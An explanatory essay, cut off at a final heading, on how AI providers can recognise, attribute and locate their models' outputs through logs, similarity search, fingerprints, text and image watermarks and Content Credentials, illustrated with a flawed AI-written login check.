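# What AI Providers Can Know About Where Their Outputs End Up, and What They Owe Others

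## What a provider can know about an output after release

A provider, meaning a company that runs an AI model, can often tell after release that a text, an image or a piece of code came from its own system. It may have kept a log of prompts, outputs and account details. It may have placed a watermark in the output, a hidden statistical pattern that it can later test for with a secret key. Or it may have stored a fingerprint, a compact description of the output that it can match against later and that leaves the output unchanged. The people who use, read or depend on the provider's outputs mostly have none of these tools.

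Early work dealt mainly with telling machine-made content from human work. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, listed spam, scams, schoolwork and court evidence among the reasons to do this, but treated the need to know which company's model had made an item, for instance to settle liability, as speculative. The matter became practical in 2026, when the EU's AI Act began to require providers to mark generated text in a machine-detectable form, from 2 August for new systems and from 2 December for older ones, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Anthropic now watermarks text from its Claude models worldwide, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a text watermark for its EU users in October, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

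### A flawed login check

Suppose a provider sells a coding model. When a programmer asks it for a login page that uses one-time codes, the model tends to write the same short function, which logs a visitor in if the code they type matches the one stored for the account. When an account has no code pending, the stored value is empty, so anyone can log in to it by submitting an empty code. Over several months, the model writes this function for several hundred customers, with small differences in naming and layout. Then a security researcher finds one copy in the public code repository of a hotel-booking site and sends it to the provider.

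The provider now has three things to find out: whether this function came from its model (recognising the output), which account generated it (attributing it), and where the other copies are (locating them). Each takes different evidence, so a company that can "trace" its outputs in one of these senses may not be able to do so in the others.

Suppose the provider tests the file for its watermark and gets a positive result. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that nothing in the company's mark or key would let anyone recover the user, the organisation or the chat. A provider with such a mark would learn that its model probably wrote the function, but not who asked for it. Even a positive result may be too much to expect. The function is a short login check, and Anthropic adds that code generally carries less of the mark than other text because it leaves a model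 few free choices of wording.

Logs give the provider more evidence, but they may not show where the copy in the repository came from. A search of stored outputs for the function would return several hundred matches, because the model wrote nearly the same code each time. Any of the accounts that received it could be the source. Attribution is therefore weak because of the same repetition that makes the flaw serious, unless an unusual name in the code narrows the matches. Even a single clean match would identify only the account that generated the code, and the booking site's programmer might have copied it from a colleague or a forum.

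Knowing which account received the function is not enough for the provider to locate it. The customer may have deleted it, passed it to a client or put it on a private server that no outsider can search. The provider could instead search public repositories for the same few lines. It might find a thousand copies, but that would not show which came from its own model, because programmers were making mistakes of this sort long before language models existed, and a rival's model may make this one too.

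One answer can help a provider find another. A provider with a list of several hundred accounts can write to the customers and ask where the function went, which may well be the only way to reach copies on private servers. But the provider then depends on the customers to look and reply.

### Who stands where

Several parties stand between the model and the harm. The booking site's programmer, who is the end user, may never have dealt with the provider. She may have used a coding assistant from another firm, the deployer, which uses an AI system in its own work or product. The deployer may have bought access to the model from a cloud reseller, a company that runs other companies' models on its own machines. The person exposed to the output in this example is a hotel guest whose account anyone can open and who may not know that AI was involved. A rival provider and the state, meaning regulators,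 police and courts, observe from outside this chain.

This chain matters for attribution because an account belongs to whoever pays for it. The provider's log might identify only the coding-assistant firm, and only that firm could say which of its users typed the request.

Selling a model through a reseller can split knowledge of its outputs between two companies. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text from supported Claude models carries the watermark when customers reach them through Amazon's cloud division AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Some Claude models on Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to them, require data retention. For these, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, may review them itself and does not share them with the model's maker. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*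 adds that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run the model there. Anthropic therefore has the key needed to recognise a Bedrock output, while only AWS has the logs needed to attribute it, for up to 30 days.

That split is set by contract and could have been different. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers who wanted two new Claude models had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS now labels that setting "legacy" and says the sharing does not take place. What AWS itself keeps also depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all Bedrock traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but for most OpenAI models it keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged.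 For those OpenAI models, AWS would have no record of a login check that the classifier did not flag.

Records do not last much longer when a provider sells directly. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a 30-day limit for inputs and outputs sent through its API (the interface other software uses to call the model), with exceptions for usage policy enforcement, legal duties and services where the customer controls retention. OpenAI also keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. In the login case, the model had been writing the function for months before the researcher's message arrived, so most of the relevant records would already be gone. A watermark has no such time limit, as long as the provider keeps the key.

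The table sets out what each party can see by default when the output is text or code.

| Party | Recognise | Attribute | Locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider selling directly | Yes, if the output has a detectable mark or a log still holds it | To the paying account, while the log lasts | Public copies only |
| Provider selling through a reseller such as Bedrock | By watermark only | No | Public copies only |
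| Cloud reseller | By matching against traffic it has kept | To its own customer, while it keeps the traffic | Public copies only |
| Deployer | From its own records | To its own users, if it keeps records | In its own product and systems |
| End user | From memory or saved chats | Their own requests only | Wherever they put the copy |
| Person exposed | No | No | The copy in front of them |
| Rival provider | No; its key fits only its own marks | No | Public copies only |
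| State | Only with access to the provider's detector | Only by legal demand to whoever holds a log | Public copies only |

The last column is nearly the same in every row because providers have no special knowledge of where their outputs have gone. They have an advantage in the first two columns, which helps with the third only indirectly. When somebody has found copies, a provider can say which are probably its own, and it may know whom to ask about the rest.

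### The asymmetry

A provider has an informational advantage over another party about a given output when it can run a test or search a record that helps answer one of the three questions, and the other party can neither do the same nor get an equally good answer another way. Often the other party does not know that the provider can do this, and so does not ask, but the provider would have the advantage even if the other party knew.

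Defined this way, a provider's advantage is always over someone in particular and on a particular question. Stellman (2026) observed in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test for Claude's watermark, because the labs tightly control detectors and keys. The hotel guest is in that position. A fact-checker may not be, since Anthropic offers its detector to eligible regulators, police forces, newsrooms, researchers and some others. With images, the provider may have no advantage on recognition, because OpenAI lets anyone check supported image and audio files on a public page. OpenAI's text detector is open only to approved researchers and expert organisations and, as Rijo noted, it reports whether a mark is present without naming a user or showing a prompt. Access to that tool therefore removes the provider's advantage on recognition but leaves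 its advantage on attribution unchanged.

Srinivasan pointed out that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so a negative result doesn't rule out that another company's model made the item. Commercial AI detectors try to identify AI outputs more generally by looking for stylistic patterns. Anthropic treats this as a different method, which these firms use because they lack Anthropic's watermark key. The public can use these detectors to make a guess, while the provider can test for its watermark, so the provider's advantage is one of degree.

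Being able to test an output, testing it and knowing where it came from are separate things. A provider with a working key can test the booking site's file, but somebody has to run the test. What the provider then knows depends on the result, and it learns little from a negative one, since Anthropic lists short passages, heavy editing and some older models among the reasons Claude's own text may show no mark. A provider can also learn about a file without any special ability. The researcher's message is enough for it to know that the flaw exists, whoever wrote the function.

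The programmer Willison (2024), commenting on a *Wall Street Journal* report that drew on internal documents, noted that OpenAI had had working prototypes of a text watermark for a couple of years but had not shipped them. The work was not secret, since Srinivasan had already described OpenAI's approach to text watermarking in January 2024. If a provider releases text without a watermark, it cannot add one to that text later, so having the technology does not help it identify those outputs. It can, however, search a log at any time until it deletes it.

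### Three hard cases

Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. If the booking site's programmer had used such a model on her own laptop, its maker would have no log and probably no watermark. Srinivasan observed that switching off a watermark in a downloaded model can be as simple as deleting a few lines of code. Under the definition, the provider has no advantage here. If anything, the programmer has the advantage, because she has the prompt and the output and the maker has neither. The exception would be a mark inside the weights, with a key that the maker kept secret. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* described how the first draft of the EU's code of practice suggested such marks, and Freshfields reported that the final version softened the requirements for model-level marking. Ordinarily, then, the advantage comes from operating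 a model rather than building it, so a company that hosts somebody else's open model for paying customers can acquire it.

A contract that forbids retention removes only part of what a provider can know about an output. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that under such terms the company does not store a customer's prompts or responses at rest. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes a similar promise to eligible API customers. If the flawed function came from such an account at Anthropic, the company could still test the text for its watermark, but it would have no stored output to connect with the account. Rijo reported that text watermarking in OpenAI's API stays off unless the customer turns it on, so OpenAI might have neither a watermark nor a stored output. Providers do not offer these terms for every model. On Bedrock, AWS blocks requests to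 Claude Fable 5 from customers who have chosen zero retention, unless they have an exception, and AWS says that the exemption for one group of business customers lasts only until the end of 2026.

When a provider recognises a text as its model's output, that may mean only that the text passed through the model, even if a person wrote it and the model only proofread it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy a release they drafted themselves could end up with an AI signature on it. The risk is real but varies with how many of the words the model chooses. By Anthropic's account, the mark attaches only to those words, so a light proofread may leave too little to detect, while a translation carries the mark throughout. A fingerprint, by contrast, describes the whole text the model returned, so it would match the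 corrected release almost perfectly even though a person wrote nearly every word. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that even flawless detection might track a person's intellectual contribution poorly.

The same problem can arise with code. Suppose the booking site's programmer wrote the faulty comparison by hand and asked the model only to improve the comments. Anthropic says comments are one of the places in code where a watermark can appear, since their wording can vary. The provider's test on the file could then come back positive even though the programmer introduced the flaw. If the provider had kept a log of her original prompt, it would show that the flaw was already in the code she submitted.

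## How a provider recognises its own outputs

The simplest way for a provider to recognise an output is to search for it in its own log. An exact search finds every stored output that contains the same characters in the same order. Chance matches are rare for longer passages, but the search misses a copy if even one character has changed. In the login case, the model varied the names and layout from one customer to the next. An exact search for the booking site's file might therefore find only one account, or none if the programmer renamed something after pasting the code. To find the several hundred near-copies, the provider needs a search that tolerates small differences.

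### Searching a log by similarity

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents and evaluates such a search. The provider converts each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, and stores the vector. To check a suspect text, the provider converts it the same way and computes its similarity to every stored vector, on a scale where identical texts score 1. If the highest score passes a threshold, the provider counts the text as its own. A lower threshold catches more reworded copies but also misidentifies more human writing that resembles a stored output.

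For their largest test, Krishna and colleagues used two databases of 15 million outputs each, one of book passages and one of Wikipedia-style text, and had a second model reword a sample of 2,000. With the threshold set so that the search wrongly flagged 1% of human-written passages, it found 97.3% of the reworded book passages and 80.4% of the reworded Wikipedia ones. With only a million stored outputs, it had found 98.3% and 90.0%. The drop on Wikipedia-style text suggests that detection could be worse for a large provider, whose log would be far bigger. Krishna and colleagues estimated that even five million queries a day would produce almost two billion entries in a year, a size they lacked the resources to test. They also thought that a 1% false-positive rate was probably too high for real use.

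Log search still held up better under rewording than anything else they tried. Heavy rewording of long answers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cut a watermark's detection rate from 100% to 55.8%, while a search of 3,000 stored answers found 97.8% of the reworded answers. But *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which rewording the text five times in a row cut the accuracy of log search by 75%.

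Short passages are also harder to recognise. When Krishna and colleagues searched with only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), they found fewer than a quarter of the reworded texts, and results levelled off only at about 50 tokens. They warned that recognition may be impossible where a task leaves few possible answers. All their experiments used prose. The login check is short code with only a few sensible forms, so their success rates probably overstate how well a provider could recognise it.

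A log can also contain text that the model did not originate. If a user asked for the Gettysburg Address and the model recited it, every copy of the speech will match the log. Krishna and colleagues suggested searching the model's training data as well, so that the provider can set such matches aside. The same check would help with code, where a model may repeat a routine that programmers have copied from one another for years.

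If a log is complete for the relevant period, failing to find a text in it is evidence that the provider's model did not write it. Krishna and colleagues suggested that a provider could use its log this way to defend itself in a lawsuit over malicious text. Given the 30-day limits described above, few providers could do this for anything older than a month, and none could do it for a customer with a zero-retention contract. Storage costs are not the obstacle, since the same researchers estimated that everything ChatGPT wrote in a month of 2023 would fit into about 5 terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk.

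Privacy law and contracts are stricter limits. Krishna and colleagues argued that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets a provider temporarily override a user's deletion request in order to detect AI text, because the law makes exceptions for legal claims and freedom of expression. This is a legal opinion from computer scientists. The 2023 survey was more cautious, noting that the GDPR might limit how much a provider can store.

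One compromise would be to delete the text and keep only the vectors, but the provider could then no longer use BM25, which gave the best results. BM25 is a long-established search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, so it needs the original text. In one test on a mixed database, it found 95.2% of heavily reworded GPT-2 answers, while vectors based on meaning found 75.4%. A customer who has paid for zero retention might also object that a vector computed from a response is still a record of it.

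### Fingerprints of images, sound and style

Images and sound suit fingerprinting better than text does. An ordinary hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, changes completely if one pixel changes, while a perceptual hash changes only slightly. A simple perceptual hash shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. A resized or recompressed copy gives nearly the same 64 digits, so the provider can compare two pictures by counting the positions where their digits differ. For sound, a program can make a similar code from the strongest frequencies in each short stretch of a recording. The provider can delete the file and keep only its code.

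Hash matching finds only material that is already on the list. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the company compared images and videos uploaded to its video generator with known child sexual abuse material, using a tool from the organisation Thorn. It also ran a separate classifier to catch material that nobody had yet hashed. A provider looking for its own outputs has an easier job, because it can fingerprint each one as the model makes it.

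OpenAI seems to have done something like this for Sora. The 2024 document lists an internal reverse video search tool that the company's investigators could use to judge whether Sora had made a given video. *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), published at the launch of Sora 2, described internal reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", and *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) repeated the statement. The *Sora 2 System Card* is worded more cautiously and mentions internal tools to "help assess" whether OpenAI's products made a video or audio clip.

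The March statement includes no error rate or description of what the tools store. The name "reverse search" suggests that they compare a video with copies or fingerprints of past outputs. In 2024 OpenAI was planning research into "reverse embedding search", which would presumably compare vectors, as Krishna and colleagues did with text. An index of past videos could also record which account made each one, but OpenAI has claimed only that it can trace videos to Sora. It closed Sora on 26 April 2026, but the videos will keep circulating, and OpenAI will be able to recognise them by search only while it keeps the index.

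A model's habits of style are another kind of fingerprint for text, and this one needs no storage. Anthropic gives the example of AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly". Detection software can pick up such habits, or it can measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Neither approach is reliable. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) tested two well-known detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on several collections of text. Their average scores were 71.2 and 70.1, on a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing gives 50. Given one AI text and one human text, each detector would pick the wrong one as AI-written about three times in ten.

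Those scores measure how well a detector tells machine text from human text. A provider also has to tell its own model's text from its rivals', and a detector that does well at one task may do badly at the other. For instance, a classifier trained to sort texts among five known models may attribute a text to one of them even when a sixth model or a person wrote it.

Because a provider has the model itself, it can calculate exactly how likely the model was to write each word in response to a given prompt. This could help it recognise its own outputs, but it usually doesn't have the prompt when somebody sends it a stray text. OpenAI tried a trained classifier instead and withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Krishna and colleagues found that it caught only 30% of texts from OpenAI's own GPT-3.5 at a 1% false-positive rate. Style would be even less useful for identifying the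 login check, because its few lines follow the conventions of the programming language and could have come from almost anyone.

### The green-list test

A watermark is a pattern the provider deliberately adds to its model's outputs, so the provider does not have to rely on the model's own habits to recognise them. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme simple enough to work through by hand.

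A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Before the draw, the watermarking software uses the previous token, and a secret key if the provider wants to keep the test private, to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. This often tips the choice towards a green token when several tokens are about equally likely, but the model still picks a red token if it is the only one that fits.

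To test a text, the provider rebuilds the lists from the text and the key and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the prompt nor the model. Suppose first that the writer did not have the key. Each of the T tokens then has a chance γ of being green, like a toss of a weighted coin. The expected number of green tokens is γT. Each token adds γ(1−γ) to the variance, so the standard deviation of the count is √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the provider counts g green tokens, the test score is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the expected count:

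z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

In a 200-token passage with half the vocabulary green at each step, unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the provider counts 130, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should pass by chance about 3 times in 100,000, so the provider would conclude that its model wrote at least part of the passage. In their experiment with 200-token passages, marked text had 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives a z of about 8.4, and the test caught 98.4% of the passages. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had few plausible next tokens to choose from.

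Code often leaves the model few free choices. Suppose that in 200 tokens of code, syntax and logic determine 160 and the model is free to choose 40. If the watermark works as well as before on the free choices, 65% of them, or 26, are green. About 80 of the other 160 are green by chance. The total is 106, compared with 100 expected in unmarked text, so z = 6/7.07, or about 0.85. Roughly one unmarked text in five would score that high, so the provider can learn almost nothing from the result.

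A longer sample would raise the provider's z-score, which grows with the square root of the length. At these rates, prose passes the threshold of 4 at about 180 tokens, while code with one free choice in five needs about 4,400, or 25 times as many. The provider could also try to count only the free choices, perhaps by running the code through its model to see where there had been alternatives. With 26 green tokens out of 40, this raises z to about 1.9, still far below the threshold.

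Pooling the several hundred copies of the login check would not help much either. A token's colour depends only on the token before it and the key, so a given pair of consecutive tokens always scores the same, and each copy would mostly repeat the same evidence. Repetition can even cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name many times will look marked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommended counting each pair of tokens only once.

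*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that the z-score can produce more false positives than the formula predicts, although in its simulations the two rates were almost the same when the vocabulary was large compared with the length of the text. A careful provider would check the predicted rate against real human writing before relying on it. Even if the formula is right, a provider that tested a million unmarked files would expect about 30 false matches.

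Mixing in human text also weakens the result. If someone puts the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens into a document with 200 tokens of their own, their words add about 100 green tokens, for a total of 230 out of 400. z falls from 4.2 to 3.0, so the document no longer passes, even though it contains the whole passage.

### SynthID and its tournament

The green list slightly changes how the model writes, since it makes half the vocabulary more likely at every step. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which marks text without favouring any word on average. It chooses each token through a knockout tournament.

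Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and" and must choose the next word. The software combines the secret key with the last four tokens to make a random seed, then uses the seed to derive three scoring functions. Each function gives every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The model then draws eight candidates according to its ordinary probabilities, for example "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "windy" once.

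The software pairs the candidates at random and keeps the word in each pair that scores higher under the first function, settling ties with a coin toss. Suppose this function gives "grey" and "windy" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. In the first pair, "grey" beats "overcast". In the next two, "grey" is paired with "grey" and "overcast" with "overcast", so one of each goes through. In the fourth, "windy" wins a coin toss against "grey". The software then pairs the four remaining words and scores them with the second function, which gives a 1 only to "overcast". "Overcast" beats one "grey", and the other "grey" wins a coin toss against "windy". In the final, the third function gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, so the model writes "overcast".

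Anyone with the key can later work out the three scores for "overcast" in that position, which are 0, 1 and 1. The detector averages these scores over the whole text. Unmarked text should average about one half, and marked text should average higher, because words with high scores tend to win their matches.

The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model had, as it does with the green list. In a single round with two equally likely words, the two candidates are the same word half the time, and the winner's average score is then 0.5. When they differ, the winner scores 1 three times in four, which brings the overall average to 0.625. If the model is certain of the next word, the candidates are always the same and the average stays at 0.5. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, so watermarks of this kind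 may carry less evidence per word as models improve.

Before the key sets the scores, both candidates in a match are equally likely to win, so the tournament does not change the word probabilities on average. To check this with users, Google sent some of its Gemini chatbot's queries to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million responses with and without the mark. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance. The researchers generally used 30 rounds instead of three, which slowed one test model by only 0.57%. Later rounds add less evidence than early ones because each round reduces the choice left for the next.

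A provider can also let the detector abstain when the score is unclear. Dathathri and colleagues did this, which kept the error rate low on the texts that the detector did classify. Abstaining would be the right result for most short pieces of code.

Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced the text version of SynthID in May 2024, and the company released it as open source that October. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reported that the software marks text while the model is writing it, but marks an image after the model has made it. According to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, Google now uses SynthID in most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

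Google's rivals have adopted SynthID too. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID marks for the company's images in May, through a partnership with Google, and for supported audio in July. OpenAI added its EU text watermark in October, but its notice on the same page did not name the method. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text in Claude. SynthID-Text changes only how the software draws each word and needs no retraining, which helps explain how Anthropic could add the mark to models as old as Claude Opus 3.

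Claude's mark does not identify the user because each choice depends only on the key and the preceding words. A provider could in principle use a separate key for each account. With several older Claude models, the mark may not appear reliably if the customer changes the settings that control how random the output is, as one would expect of a method that depends on random choices.

Anthropic acknowledges that the score also cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. A longer sample would not help, because a model that rewrites a person's whole essay chooses nearly as many of the words as one that writes it from scratch.

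The United Nations University notes that the glossary of the EU's code of practice excludes text of fewer than 200 tokens. The login check that caused the trouble would probably be shorter than that, so it might carry no mark even if the provider fully followed the code.

Positive results also need some caution. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that people can weaken or forge watermarks. A model trained on watermarked text may also pick up traces of the watermark. If someone accuses a provider based on a watermark, the provider could use a log from the relevant period to check whether its model wrote the text, but once that log is gone, the watermark is the only evidence it has.

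### Watermarks that nobody else can detect

A user without the key could in principle discover a green-list watermark by asking a model many questions and noticing that it favours certain words after certain others. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that a provider can mark text without leaving any such trace, given a standard assumption in cryptography.

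Under their strict definition, a watermark is undetectable if no tester with realistic computing power can tell the marked model from the original, unmarked one noticeably better than by guessing. The tester may send any prompts, choose each one in light of earlier answers, and query the original model for comparison. The watermark therefore cannot make the text worse in any way a user could notice, since the user could then tell the models apart by the difference in quality.

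The basic construction treats text as a string of ones and zeros. Suppose the model gives the next digit a probability p of being 1. Normally the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if the number is no greater than p. The watermarked version takes the number, u, from a secret sequence instead. To anyone without the sequence, u looks random, and the software still writes a 1 with probability p.

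Someone who has the sequence can check whether the text follows it. In marked text, u tends to be small where the model wrote a 1 and large where it wrote a 0, so the detector gives each digit a score of ln(1/u) if it is a 1 and ln(1/(1−u)) if it is a 0. The score averages 1 per digit in unmarked text and 1 + ln 2 × H in marked text, where H is the entropy of the model's choice in bits, a measure of how unpredictable the choice was. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, H is 1 and the average score is about 1.69. When one digit has a 99% probability, the average is only about 1.06, and when it has a 100% probability, the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

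If a provider used the same secret sequence twice, a user who repeated a prompt would get the same answer and might notice. Christ and colleagues solved this by having the model begin each response with ordinary randomness. Once the opening contains enough randomness, the software combines that opening with the secret key to produce a fresh sequence for the rest. The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible point and looks for one after which the text scores unusually high.

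If a provider used such a scheme, nobody without the key could tell that a text was marked, or even that the provider used a watermark at all. If the provider denied using one, outsiders could not check the denial by testing the model's outputs. They would have to rely on disclosure, an inspection of the provider's systems or a leak. This gives the provider a larger advantage than in the case described earlier, where the public knows that a mark exists but cannot test for it.

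The provider could give up this advantage without making its text worse. Christ and colleagues point out that if it published the key, anyone could run the test and the text would read just as well, although the watermark would no longer be undetectable. Whether to watermark text and whether to keep the watermark secret are therefore separate decisions.

The method has limits that better engineering cannot remove. Christ and colleagues showed that an undetectable watermark cannot mark an output that involved too little random choice, because any change to an answer the model was almost certain to give would be noticeable. A very short, standard piece of code like the login check may be too predictable to mark. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a user who queries the model enough can remove any undetectable watermark. However, their scheme almost never flags text that someone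 wrote without the key. They considered this essential because style-based detectors had already led to false accusations against students, and more often against people who were not native English speakers.

SynthID-Text offers a weaker guarantee. Dathathri and colleagues designed the mark to leave the probabilities within a single response unchanged on average, but they report that it somewhat reduces the variety between responses to the same prompt. A tester who asked the same question many times might notice this. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents two newer designs, an efficient one tested on two open models and a theoretical one with a proof of undetectability. The use of two separate designs suggests that provable undetectability and practical efficiency were still hard to combine in late 2025.

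### Labels that anyone can read

Content Credentials are signed notes in a file's metadata, under the open C2PA standard. The provider's software writes a statement about how it made the file, adds a hash of the file's contents and signs the result with a private key. Anyone, not just the provider, can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the contents or the statement. Anthropic attaches these notes to image files that Claude produces or processes, without any information about the user, and says that any C2PA-aware tool can read them.

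The label can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is easy to lose. OpenAI, which has added Content Credentials to its images since 2024, says that uploading an image, changing its file format, resizing it or taking a screenshot can strip or break them. It therefore also adds SynthID, a signal hidden in the picture itself that can often survive a screenshot. OpenAI's public checker looks for both. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the image may have lost its marks.

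A credential also has to be attached to a file. When a programmer copies a function from a chat window into a repository, the function keeps whatever text watermark it has, but there is no credential to copy with it. Anthropic adds credentials only where Claude creates files, so a customer who receives plain text through a cloud platform gets no credential.

The provider therefore has little besides the log to help it recognise the login check as its own. The table suggests that a long report or a video would be easier to recognise.

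| Method | What the provider needs | What it survives | What a match reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact log search | The stored output | Copying without changes | That the model returned this passage, and to which account if the log records it |
| Similarity search of a log | Stored outputs or their vectors, and about 50 tokens to search with | Light edits and usually one round of rewording | A probable original, and its account if the log records it |
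| Perceptual fingerprint of an image or sound | A code computed from each output | Resizing, recompression and small edits | That the file closely resembles a past output |
| Style | Examples of the model's writing, or the model itself | Copying and light edits | Weak evidence that a machine, or a certain model, wrote it |
| Text watermark | The key, and enough free word choices in the text | Copying and light edits, but not a full rewrite | That the model probably chose some of the words |
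| Image or audio watermark | A detector for the hidden signal | Often screenshots and changes of format | That the provider's tools made or processed the file |
| Content Credentials | The file with its metadata intact; anyone can read it | Copying of the intact file | Who signed the label, and what it states about how they made the file |

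## From recognising an output to knowing where it is

All of these methods need an item to test. A watermark does not notify the provider when a user pastes a text into an email or publishes it on a website. To locate its outputs, a provider must therefore obtain items from outside, however accurate its detector is. In the login case, the researcher supplied the first file, but the provider would have to collect more files to test itself or get them from somebody who has them.

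### Where the items come from

The largest supply of content to check is the open web. Search engines build their indexes with crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find. Google has both a widely used watermark and a search index. In *SynthID-Image*, a Google DeepMind paper, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) expected detectors to run at growing scale until they check most of what people share on the web, for instance in social media, web search and the collection of training data, so they treated the detector's speed as a likely bottleneck.

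Google's public tools do less than that forecast describes. Google's *New ways to access About this image* describes a feature that looks for a SynthID mark when a user asks about a particular picture. In May 2026 the company extended such checks in Search and Chrome to video and audio. Google could presumably test every picture in its index the same way, but the feature is not evidence that it does.

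A provider without a search engine can still get a crawl from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 5.1 million pages from the archive to estimate how much of the web contains AI text. A provider could download the same pages and test them with its own key. A firm that only sells API access starts with neither a crawl nor a platform, but a crawl is much easier to get. The archive would be less complete and less current than a search engine's index, because it holds only the pages its crawler saved, as they were on the day it saved them.

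A company that runs a social network can test each upload as it arrives. It can also see which account posted a copy and how many people viewed it, so recognising an output there also locates it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) surveyed the detectors that large technology companies had released. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has its own watermark, Content Seal. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses hidden watermarks and signed metadata. TikTok says that AI content from ByteDance's tools usually already carries a label on its platforms, and that its public detector is for copies elsewhere. These tests work only while the mark survives. In July, Reuters found that Meta's public tool missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

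People also bring items to a provider when they use its detector. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced an upload page for Google's early testers, and Google later added similar checks to its Gemini chatbot. People had used the checks 50 million times by May 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*. That same month, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. Even if every check had been on a different one of these, people would have checked only one in 2,000.

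An uploaded file shows only that a copy exists, unless the user says where it came from. Meta's tool is more informative because it also accepts the address of a public page. Whether a provider may keep and reuse what people submit depends on its terms.

Coding agents may be a better way to locate code than any crawl. These AI tools read and edit the files in a customer's repository, and send parts of them to a model that often runs on the provider's own machines. If the booking site's programmer asks an agent to change the login page, the agent will probably send the flawed function to the model. The provider could search incoming text for the function to find copies in private repositories. However, it would see only the files a task required, from customers who still used the agent, and its contracts might forbid the search. This is possible given how the agents work, but that does not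 show that any provider does it.

Finally, a platform or an investigator may send a tip. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes how the company began investigating a Russian campaign after reviewing indicators in a threat report from Meta. Tips cover very little of the web, but each one concerns an item that somebody already has a reason to suspect.

The table compares what the main companies could test with what they have made public.

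| Company | Marks it can test for | Items it could test | What is public about its ability to locate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID in images, audio, video and most text | Its search index, YouTube, submitted files | It has shown checks on request; its researchers expect routine checks of most shared content |
| Meta | Content Seal | Posts on its social networks, submitted files and page addresses | It has shown a public checker; EBU reports that it already used detection internally |
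| ByteDance | Hidden watermarks and Content Credentials | TikTok uploads, submitted files | It says AI content from its own tools usually carries a label on its platforms |
| OpenAI | SynthID in images and audio; a text watermark for EU users | Submitted files, public pages | It has shown matches between outputs and public posts in particular investigations |
| Anthropic | A text watermark; Content Credentials on image files | Submitted texts, public pages, files its coding agent reads | Any use of the agent to locate outputs is an inference |
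| Firm selling only API access | A text watermark, if it uses one | Customers' prompts, if it may search them; public pages | Only an inference from what it could collect |

### How often a flag is right

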